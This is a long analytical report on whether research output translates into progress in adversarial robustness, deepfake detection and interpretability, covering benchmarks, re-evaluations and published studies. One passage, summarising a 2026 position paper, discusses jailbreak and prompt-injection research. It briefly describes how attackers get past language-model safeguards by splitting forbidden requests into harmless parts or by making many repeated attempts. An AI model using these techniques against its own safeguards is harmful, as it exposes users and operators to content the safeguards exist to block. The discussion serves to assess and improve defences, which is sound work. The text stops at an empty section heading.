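The continued list added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 2,900 a year. Carlini's list had grown by an average of about 2,200 a year since late 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) found that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard went at least a year and a half without a new entry while papers kept appearing at least as fast as before. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted, and some researchers who might have built them have moved to language models.

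### Where the points came from

All six records in the table rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier as it learns and train it on the altered images. The idea was several years old by 2019, and the later gains came largely from putting more resources into it.

The leaderboard allows a rough breakdown of the gains, because researchers have kept using the network design that held the record in 2019. By 2023 that design had reached 67.31 per cent, a gain of 7.8 points from better training methods and more images. The same team then got 70.69 per cent with a larger network, another 3.4 points. Many of the extra training images were artificial. Image generators had become good enough to make convincing pictures, and robustness researchers used them to produce as many CIFAR-like images as they had the computing power to train on.

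Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed this furthest. They trained their record model on some 300 million different generated images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They also found that the previous record-holder was too large for the computing power used to train it. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same computing power on more images, reached 71.59 per cent. So about 0.9 points of their 3-point gain over the previous record came from a better balance between model size and number of images, and the other 2.1 from more computing power.

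Much of the record's rise therefore depended on image generators and computing power from outside the subfield. The subfield's own contribution, including the discovery that generated images help, came from a handful of papers. A forecaster in 2020 might have learned more about the 2024 score by watching image generators than by counting robustness papers.

### Defences that failed a second test

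A published defence adds to the paper count whether or not it works. Several groups have re-tested published defences to see how many work.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but had no mathematical guarantee. Six failed completely and a seventh failed in part. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

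Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These should have been harder to defeat, because their developers had already tried attacks tailored to them, but all thirteen failed. The researchers chose them to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole literature. The nine ICLR defences in the earlier study come closer to a complete set, though only for one conference in one year.

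Smaller overstatements were even more common. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. In a typical mild case, RobustBench now lists a 2020 model at 53.42 per cent, although its developers reported 58 per cent.

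On the strictest reading, the premise that attempts yield advances held for two of the nine attempts at ICLR 2018. A failed defence also adds two papers to the count, one proposing it and one defeating it, while classifiers remain as easy to fool as before. The failures did leave researchers with better ways of testing, including AutoAttack, but robustness scores don't measure that kind of advance.

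Re-evaluation probably explains the disagreement about the current record too. In June 2024, researchers released MeanSparse, which modifies a finished model to damp small variations in its internal signals. Bunzel reports AutoAttack scores that put the modified models first on all four of the leaderboard's main tests, but Croce and colleagues now list the same models two to three points lower.

| Test | Model before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, per Bunzel | With MeanSparse, per Croce and colleagues |
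|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, changes up to 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

On each test, the modification first appeared to add between 1.6 and 2.6 points but now leaves the model slightly worse than before. Most likely someone ran a stronger attack than AutoAttack, since the leaderboard's maintainers accept outside evaluations and want to show the best-known figure for each model. So a record can fall when someone tests the record-holding model with a stronger attack. The safest figure for 2024 is therefore 73.71 per cent, though even that is only the lowest score anyone has yet found for that model.

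### What a perfect score would mean

If the record kept rising by 1.1 points per thousand papers, the number of papers needed to solve the benchmark would depend on what score counts as solving it, and that score is not 100 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers (parameters), on datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

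loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where loss is a measure of the model's errors, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent, so their formula predicts that no amount of computing power or data would take this method further.

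To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The people scored 25 points lower on these, on average, than on the original versions. If we assume they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set is 90.46 per cent, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

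The explanation is that the permitted changes, though small, sometimes alter what the picture shows. The researchers judged an altered image valid if two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the best model's 2,629 recorded failures, more than a quarter, were invalid. Some of these images had become unrecognisable. In 39 per cent of the invalid ones, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer. A picture that started as a horse, for example, might now look like something else to them, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct label.

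| Measure | Best model | Average person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The evidence for the ceiling is suggestive but thin in places. The labellers were three colleagues, and they saw only images altered to fool one model. The formula comes from a single family of network designs and extrapolates far beyond the largest experiment. Still, two different methods gave nearly the same result, and anyone can inspect the invalid images.

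If the ceiling is about 90 per cent, the record has risen 46 per cent of the way there from its 2019 level. At 1.1 points per thousand papers, the rest would take about 15,000 more papers. Publishing that many at the current rate would take about five years from September 2025, so robustness on CIFAR-10 would reach human level in late 2030.

This forecast is not credible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level robustness by scaling up existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. They conclude that closing the remaining gap will require better training algorithms and network designs. Those might arrive in one paper next year or not at all. The average gain per paper over the past 12,700 papers is a poor guide to when, because so much of that gain came from extra computing power.

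Even a score of 90 per cent would not settle the original problem. Researchers chose the 8/255 rule as a stand-in because they could measure it, and real attackers need not respect it. This kind of robustness also does not always carry over to accidental damage. When Croce and colleagues tested four models on images with heavy simulated fog, the ordinary classifier got 74.4 per cent right, while the three robust ones got between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Adversarial training does help, however, when results are averaged over many kinds of damage.

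### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A classifier that resists attacks is of little use if it makes too many mistakes on unaltered images. Papers on defences usually report accuracy on these images but seldom give the accuracy of a comparable ordinary classifier, so Bunzel compared the two for all 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four main tests. The accuracy gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

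| Test | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary classifier | Gap to an ordinary classifier of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, changes up to 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the best ordinary classifiers often use newer designs and far more data. It is still inexact, because for about half of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary classifier of the same design and used a related one instead. On CIFAR-100, including only exact matches reduces the average gap from 17.5 points to 14.0, but only ten models remain.

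Averages over every model since 2018 are a poor guide to the best models now. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, against 99.5 for the best ordinary classifier. They misclassify about 6 images in 100, compared with 1 in 200. The gap nearly disappears if the comparison is with the ordinary classifier that RobustBench includes for reference. The 2024 record-holder scores 93.68 per cent, only 1.1 points lower. But it was trained with hundreds of millions of generated images, which might also have improved an ordinary classifier.

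The record score misses part of what researchers have gained, because accuracy on unaltered images has risen too. In the table of CIFAR-10 records, it rose with every new record for robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the average robust model labelled 62.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly in 2019 and 77.4 per cent in 2024. The record score also leaves out methods that improve only the balance between the two accuracies. One 2024 CIFAR-10 entry pairs a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19 per cent on unaltered images and 69.71 per cent under attack. It set no record, but someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer it to the model that did.

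### Has the field made progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who helped to build the field, give the most pessimistic verdict on it in *Position*, an ICML conference paper whose full title ends "Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that a decade of research has left even the small-changes problem largely unsolved, and that the study of attacks on language models is in a worse state. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, took part in the re-evaluations that defeated so many defences. Few people know the failures better, but the paper is not an independent confirmation of those results.

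Their argument is mostly about measurement. With images, researchers agree that an attack succeeds if it changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and makes the model's label wrong. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards, have no such definition because nobody has a formal test for "harmful". Researchers often ask another language model to judge, but it makes mistakes too. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may type.

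The tools for testing have got weaker too. For image classifiers, automatic searches find better attacks than people do, which is why a fixed program such as AutoAttack is useful. For language models, the strongest attacks often come from skilled people working by hand, and researchers cannot rerun that work as they can a program. Many of the most important models also run on a company's servers and change without notice, so a result from one month may not apply to the next. Rando and colleagues examine six lines of research, including jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), and find some mix of these difficulties in each.

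Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real ones. The 8/255 rule was always a simplification, and the field could have invented similar toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but chose to study realistic attackers. On this view, measurable progress is slower because researchers are working on something that matters more. Rando and colleagues accept that the old problem was artificial, but answer that researchers who cannot solve a precise problem have little hope with a vague one. They recommend that papers aimed at scientific understanding return to narrow, clearly defined questions.

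Another reply is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks. A classifier must label each image correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid producing certain things, such as instructions for explosives, whatever the context. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

Some companies use several layers of protection, which make harmful answers less likely but still possible. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they object that layers and secrecy make it harder for outsiders to find out how well the protection works.

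For a forecaster, the most important disagreement is about average and worst cases. Many people in the field point out that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may well be true of the typical attack, but they see barely any improvement against the best attacks, and most of the work they cite dates from 2025 or earlier. Whether the average-case gain counts as progress depends on how many times an attacker can try. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, a person who tries it once will almost certainly fail, but a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. Newer models therefore help a company much more against casual misuse than against a determined attacker, unless the company can also limit the number of attempts.

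The narrow rules of the image problem gave researchers a score that they could compare over five years and correct when someone found a better attack. Jailbreak research has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so an analyst repeating this comparison for language models would have plenty of papers to count but no comparable series of scores.

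## Deepfake detection: near-perfect test scores and weak results on real fakes

Deepfake detectors are programs that score how likely it is that an image, video or sound recording was made or altered with AI. Unlike the robustness test, the problem they address keeps changing, because people keep releasing better image, video and voice generators. The literature is growing fast and benchmark scores are close to perfect, and several groups have now also tested the detectors on fakes that people circulated.

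### Counting the papers

*A Decade of Deepfake Research in the Generative AI Era, 2014–2024* (Acim, Boukhlif and colleagues, 2025) found 410 articles in Web of Science, a commercial index of journals and conferences. The number published each year rose from 1 in 2014 to 124 in 2024, an average growth rate of 61.94 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 17 months.

That rate depends heavily on the single article from 2014. If the search had found two articles from that year, the same formula would give 51 per cent. The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user with that name posted face-swapped videos, so the 2014 article must have matched one of the search's broader terms, such as "forgery" or "spoofing".

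The totals vary even more. *Unveiling Trends in Deepfake Research* (Paul and Dutta, 2025) found 1,548 publications in Scopus for 2018 to 2023, while an earlier Scopus study that Acim and colleagues cite found only 217 for the longer period of 2011 to 2024. Another earlier study found 918 articles in Web of Science for 2018 to 2023, more than twice as many as Acim and colleagues found there over a longer period. These differences, sevenfold in Scopus, probably arise because the analysts searched for different words and excluded different kinds of document.

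*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) shows how an analyst's choices can shrink a publication count. Raza ran 40 keyword searches in the OpenAlex database and got 13,159 records. Requiring a deepfake-related term in the title or abstract left 5,271. She then dropped predatory journals, duplicates, older papers with few citations and everything from 2026, which left 3,124. Keeping only papers from well-known venues and preprints with at least five citations left 438, a thirtieth of the original. All three studies still report rapid growth.

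### Near-perfect scores on laboratory fakes

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold for calling an item fake, so a detector can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes at the threshold its maker has set.

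Most benchmarks follow the pattern of FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of over 1.8 million images from 1,000 YouTube videos. The detector has to tell manipulated faces from untouched ones. Two datasets followed in 2020: Celeb-DF, which uses celebrities' faces, and the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which uses paid actors.

Detectors now do extremely well on tests of this kind. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gathered the scores of nine open-source detectors on test sets their developers had chosen. Seven had an AUC of 0.95 or more. GenConViT, a video detector, averaged 0.96 over four sets that included FaceForensics++ and the Challenge. *AuViRe* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2025) introduced a detector that looks for mismatches between lip movements and speech. The detector reached 0.999 on one audio-visual benchmark and 0.998 on another with more than 343,000 test videos.

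Even in the laboratory, scores are lower when the training and test fakes come from different datasets. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that Effort, a leading detector trained on FaceForensics++, gets 0.956 on Celeb-DF but 0.843 on the Challenge videos. On Celeb-DF++, a 2025 successor to Celeb-DF with 22 more recent manipulation methods, it gets 0.851.

### Tests on fakes from real use

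An in-the-wild test uses material collected from real use. The broadest one here is Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Chandra and colleagues built from files that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most came from social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the general public. The test has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the files by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI, and they left out any file they could not classify.

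| Type | Average AUC on developers' own test sets | Average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open-source detector after further training | Best commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The two averages cover the same three open-source detectors for each type of media. Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in AUC at 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images. Their scores for the individual detectors match the audio and image figures but give about 41 per cent for video. The percentages understate the loss, because a detector whose AUC falls by 50 per cent, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake. Eight of the nine detectors ended with an AUC below 0.60.

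The test files are probably harder to judge than those in an ordinary social media feed, because people usually sent in files they could not judge for themselves. The test also favours the commercial audio tools, because when the labellers could find no source for a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. When a senior labeller rechecked a tenth of the files, the new label differed from the original in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, so the task is not hopeless for people.

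The AuViRe detector also did much worse outside the laboratory. Koutlis and Papadopoulos worked with professional fact-checkers to collect 371 social media videos in 39 languages. The detector's AUC was 0.755 on these videos, against 0.999 in the laboratory. A threshold that caught 138 of the 146 fakes would also have flagged 141 of the 225 genuine videos as fake.

Part of that fall came from a change in scoring. Long web videos produced scattered false alarms, so the researchers scored each one by the fraction of its running time that the detector marked as manipulated. The same rule gave an AUC of only 0.845 on 1,000 laboratory videos. With the same scoring, then, the AUC was about 9 points lower on the web videos than on the laboratory ones, not 24. AuViRe also beat two earlier detectors on the web videos, the better of them by about 5 points, so some of the laboratory progress carried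 over.

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six well-known open-source detectors. Despite the title, they made the fakes themselves. They work at Sumsub, an identity-verification company, and imitated fraud by swapping faces with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make over 500,000 images. Two detectors had an AUC above 0.60 on Inswapper's fakes, and three did on SimSwap's.

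The table averages each detector's AUC over the two programs and gives the year its developers published it.

| Detector | Year | AUC on the fakes as made | AUC after shrinking the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ baseline | 2019 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MAT | 2021 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| M2TR | 2022 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| RECCE | 2022 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| SBI | 2022 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CADDM | 2023 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

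Six detectors are too few to establish a trend, but these did not improve steadily with publication date. Two of the four from 2022 and 2023 did barely better than the 2019 baseline. SBI, the best of the four, did well on unaltered fakes because its developers trained it without any deepfakes. They instead blended altered copies of the same genuine photograph, which taught it to look for the seams that face-swapping leaves. But SBI did worse than guessing when Pirogov and Artemev shrank the images to 128 pixels, which anyone trying to get a fake past a detector can do in seconds.

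### Beating a rule that calls everything fake

Accuracy, the share of items a detector labels correctly, can also mislead. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a Purdue University study, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that had spread on social media since 2018. Because most of the items were fake, one model that labelled everything fake was right on 86 per cent of the images and 82 per cent of the videos.

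This rule was the baseline for 15 detectors, 12 from universities and 3 from a US defence research programme. Only F3Net was right more often than the rule on images and videos combined. The detectors' best AUC was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos.

On this material, 14 detectors separated real from fake too poorly, or had thresholds too badly set, to improve on calling everything fake. That rule has an AUC of only 0.5, since it gives every item the same score, and most of the detectors beat that. The rule would also be wrong 99 times out of 100 on a feed where one video in a hundred is fake. The database is small and mostly American, and it contains only what reporters and researchers noticed.

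### How much a simple method can score

If good detectors fail on real fakes, what do their benchmark scores measure? Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, using a method that required almost no deepfake expertise. They took large models that others had trained for general purposes, such as representing images or speech, and left them unchanged. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal signals, to separate real items from fake ones.

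On a benchmark of AI-generated video, the probe reached an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and beat eight of the top ten. On Celeb-DF++, the probe scored 0.797, behind the best detector's 0.830 but ahead of the other seven. On a standard test of synthetic speech, the probe had an error rate of 4.8 per cent, and only one of the five leading systems had a lower one.

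The researchers conclude that a high score on these benchmarks mostly reflects how well a model represents images, video or sound in general, and is weak evidence that a detector has learned to find traces of forgery. Another reading is that general models learn to find these traces without being trained to. The probes also had a small advantage because the researchers report the best of many internal layers for each benchmark. On Celeb-DF++, some layers did no better than guessing.

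On either reading, much of the improvement from guessing to the record score came from general-purpose models, not deepfake research. Much of the gain in robustness also came from outside the subfield. A new specialised detector may beat older ones because it is built on a better general model. This kind of weak comparison also occurs in other subfields.

### A moving target

Real files differ from laboratory ones in many ways besides their date, and these differences also contribute to the poor results on real fakes. Chandra and colleagues found that detectors did much worse on videos where only some of the faces were fake, and that background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 per cent even after further training.

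The other cause is that a detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and new generators leave different ones. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, two video detectors were about 21 per cent less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer diffusion models than on the rest. After Chandra and colleagues trained them on part of the collection, the gap shrank to about 5 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that detectors only a few years old are largely obsolete.

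This changes how a paper count relates to progress. In a simple model,

performance next year = performance this year + gains from research − losses to new generators

Suppose detectors have an AUC of 0.75 on the fakes in circulation, and each year new generators lower it by 0.05 while new research raises it by the same amount. After five years and perhaps thousands of papers, the AUC is still 0.75, although without the research it would have fallen to 0.5, the level of guessing. Someone who compared the number of papers with this score would conclude that the research had achieved nothing, while someone who looked at an old benchmark would see a nearly perfect score and conclude that the problem was almost solved.

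The number of papers on deepfake detection can rise because the problem is getting worse. Better generators attract attention and funding, which bring in more researchers, so a growing threat may produce more papers whether or not detection has caught up. An analyst who ran the test of changes described earlier could find that scores on current fakes fall as the number of papers rises, even if every paper helped.

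Measuring the two terms separately would require testing the same detectors each year on that year's new fakes. Most of the tests above cover only one set of fakes, so they show that old detectors do badly but not how fast they decline.

### Detectors that keep up

The best evidence on how detectors age comes from Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, a company that sells a detector. BitMind keeps its detector current through an open competition that rewards some participants for making convincing fakes and others for submitting models that catch them. The company builds new versions of its detector from the winning designs and the new data.

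Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of a detector on one fixed set of fakes from recent generators. Between a version from November 2025 and the current one, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos. Every update improved the results, which supports the idea that fresh data keep a detector useful. But while the oldest version had not trained on fakes from the test's generators, later ones may have, so the comparison doesn't show how any version would do on next year's fakes.

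BitMind's detector also scored higher on Deepfake-Eval-2024 than the best earlier commercial tools, with an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79. The difference on images is within the margin of error. The BitMind version also dates from April 2026, over a year after Chandra and colleagues tested the other tools, so its developers had more time to train it on fakes from 2024.

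The company also reports that when the threshold is strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos, the detector catches 24 per cent of fake ones. If a platform received 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, the detector would catch 24 fakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine videos, so about four in five of its warnings would be mistaken.

University researchers have also tested commercial tools, and some of the tools did well. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images picked to be difficult, 79 of them fake. The detectors were five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that can read images, and 24 open-source tools.

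The best service, Neural Defend, had an AUC of 0.979. It correctly labelled 96 per cent of the images it judged, while calling every image fake would have been right 79 per cent of the time. Four of the five services had an AUC of 0.89 or more. The best of the 24 open-source detectors reached 0.866, but nine did worse than guessing. The seven open-source detectors that came from published academic work had a median AUC of 0.60.

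Tools with high AUCs were not always useful. Hive, a commercial service, had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 30 per cent of the fakes at the standard threshold. The test had only 21 genuine images, so one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by almost 5 percentage points, and the exact ranking of the tools therefore matters little.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with political images. Four of nine commercial tools did better than simply labeling everything fake, and the best had an AUC of 0.96. On videos, none of the three tools beat that baseline. Commercial detection of still images is clearly better than most published detectors, but commercial video detection is well behind.

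Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data, because open-source audio and video detectors came close to the commercial ones after more training on recent fakes. If so, much of the most useful work against real fakes is collecting new examples and updating old models. Companies do a lot of that work, and it seldom leads to a paper, while testing a new design on an old benchmark does.

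### Which fakes the papers are about

Even detectors that kept up with every new generator might be built for the wrong fakes. Raza sorted her 438 papers by the kind of deepfake they addressed and compared the result with reports of harm. She excluded 49 papers that addressed no particular threat, such as surveys and work on watermarks, and calculated each kind's share of the remaining 389.

| Threat | Papers, 2017–2025 | Share |
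|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned voices and other synthetic speech | 111 | 28.5% |
| Fake intimate images of private people | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spreading through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes in live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Raza found no documented case in the 2024 elections in which a deepfake video decided the result, despite widespread fears of a political catastrophe. Journalists and ordinary users, not detectors, identified most of the fakes that circulated.

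Deepfakes did serious harm elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through group chats at more than 500 schools, and over 80 per cent of the suspects police identified were minors. Criminals also use cloned voices to imitate relatives or executives on the phone. Of the 111 papers on synthetic speech, most test recordings offline, which is of limited help to someone who has to decide during a call whether a voice is real.

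Raza gives three reasons why the mismatch lasts:

- A paper that uses a familiar benchmark is easier to publish, because reviewers can compare its score with others. Ten of the 13 widely cited benchmarks she examined consist of face images or video, and none covers intimate images of private people or live calls.
- Researchers can freely share videos of celebrities and actors. They cannot share intimate images of victims, and they cannot collect child abuse material at all.
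- One fake video of a head of state attracts headlines, hearings and funding, while thousands of private cases appear as a line in an annual report.

She also answers the objection that detectors may have prevented the political catastrophe. Supporting that claim would require evidence of fakes that detection had suppressed, and she found none. A harder objection is that phone scams and school bullying are mainly matters for police, schools and platforms. Raza replies that cheap generators made the present scale of these harms possible. That is a good reason to take the harms seriously, but it doesn't show that better detectors would reduce them.

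Her figures have limits. The search terms found few papers from conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where work on intimate images and platform policy is more likely to appear. A program sorted the papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, and nobody checked a sample by hand. She estimates that if the program had wrongly put all its uncertain cases in the public-figure category, that category's share would fall to roughly half.

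The category is also broader than its name, since it includes papers that use benchmarks made with paid actors. A detector that spots swapped faces might work on anyone's face, which would make the mismatch smaller. Raza looked for papers that checked this by training on these benchmarks and testing on any of the three neglected threats, but found none. The reports of harm lean towards English-speaking countries, and they count different things, such as complaints, victims or videos.

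The main contrast would hold even if the search had missed nine in ten of the papers on the three neglected threats. The true number would then be about 20, compared with 276 on public figures.

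## Interpretability: a growing literature without an agreed measure of success

Researchers agree that a robust classifier should keep labelling inputs correctly and a deepfake detector should spot fakes, even where their benchmarks measure this badly. Success is much harder to recognise in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's inner workings. Researchers have no answer key for the billions of numbers inside a large model, so they cannot simply mark an explanation right or wrong.

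### Four ways to look inside a model

A saliency map is a heat map of an input, usually a photograph, that highlights the parts that mattered most to the model's answer. Probes, like those Pagon and colleagues fitted for deepfakes, are small classifiers applied to a model's internal signals. If a probe can pick out legal texts, the signals contain information that distinguishes them, although the model may not use it.

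A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task. In one much-studied task, the model finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Even small models answer "Mary". To find the parts responsible, researchers replace some of the model's signals with those it produces on a different sentence and see whether the answer changes. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the term mechanistic interpretability for work like this, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations.

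Sparse autoencoders belong to the same branch. Researchers turned to them because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites the model's signals at one layer as a sum of a few entries:

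x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here x is the list of signals, each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and each z is that pattern's strength, which is zero for nearly all patterns at any moment. In one typical set-up, x has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 patterns. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping few patterns active:

loss = (distance between x and the sum)² + λ × (number of active patterns)

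The number λ sets the penalty for each extra pattern. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each stands for a concept a person could name, such as baseball.

### How fast the literature grew

The 2026 conference count includes 657 interpretability papers, 28 per cent of its safety papers. The three conferences accepted only 215 safety papers of any kind through 2023, so at least 442 of the interpretability papers, about two thirds, date from 2024 or later.

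A wider definition gives a much larger count. In Ma and colleagues' study of citations, the category that includes interpretability had 938 papers in 2024 alone, after growing 46 per cent a year since 2014, which means it doubled about every 22 months. This count is larger partly because the study covered more conferences. The 2026 classification also kept explainability separate from safety, so its 657 papers probably leave out work such as explaining medical image classifiers.

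Both counts grew quickly. To tell whether the field advanced as quickly, an analyst needs to compare them with a measure of success, and researchers have proposed several.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

The field had an early warning that an explanation can look right and be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input. In the other, they trained a network on images with random labels. Either change should alter a saliency map a great deal, because the resulting network has no useful information about what the images show. Some methods produced much the same map anyway. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

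Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detection, a technique that traces the outlines in an image without using any model. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted naturally concludes that the model was responding to the bird. Developers had often judged their methods by eye, which gave them no protection against this mistake.

These tests can only show that a method is bad. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the random-weights test as a minimum that even the most naive method should meet. The results also depended on how the researchers compared the maps. For some methods, a numerical comparison found a difference between maps that looked almost identical to a person.

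### Turning up a feature, or just asking

Language models offer a more demanding test. If an autoencoder has found a model's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, then turning up that feature should make the model write about the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on 500 concepts in two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and steered its replies towards the concept. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

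score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply that scores zero on any of the three criteria gets zero overall, so a method cannot score well by making the model produce incoherent text about bridges.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, and measured that by AUC.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
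| LoRA: retrain a small add-on to the model | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means: subtract the average signals without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Word counts, with no access to the model's signals | not tested | 0.914 |

Asking the model in plain words worked more than five times as well as the autoencoder. For detection, a program that only counted words easily beat the autoencoder, but a language model wrote the test texts, which may contain telltale words. ReFT-r1's good result deserves a little caution because Wu and colleagues invented the method themselves.

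The autoencoder may have done worse in the comparison partly because of its labels. Wu and colleagues took the name of each feature from an automatic labelling system, which favours single words and misses broader ideas. When they instead used their labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917 but its steering score fell to 0.157, so a feature that reliably detects a concept may do little to make the model produce it.

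Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took more care in labeling the features. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma-2-9B, matched features to the tags that users had given the posts, and steered with the 50 best matches. On several forums the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still did worse than prompting, which also did better on these simpler concepts.

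The two results are compatible. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using the features' old labels, they got roughly the poor scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. So a careful search can find features that steer well, though most features don't. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the AI judge gave some replies a zero for topic even though they matched the requested topic. They regard steering by feature as controlled damage to a model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

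### Google DeepMind's negative results

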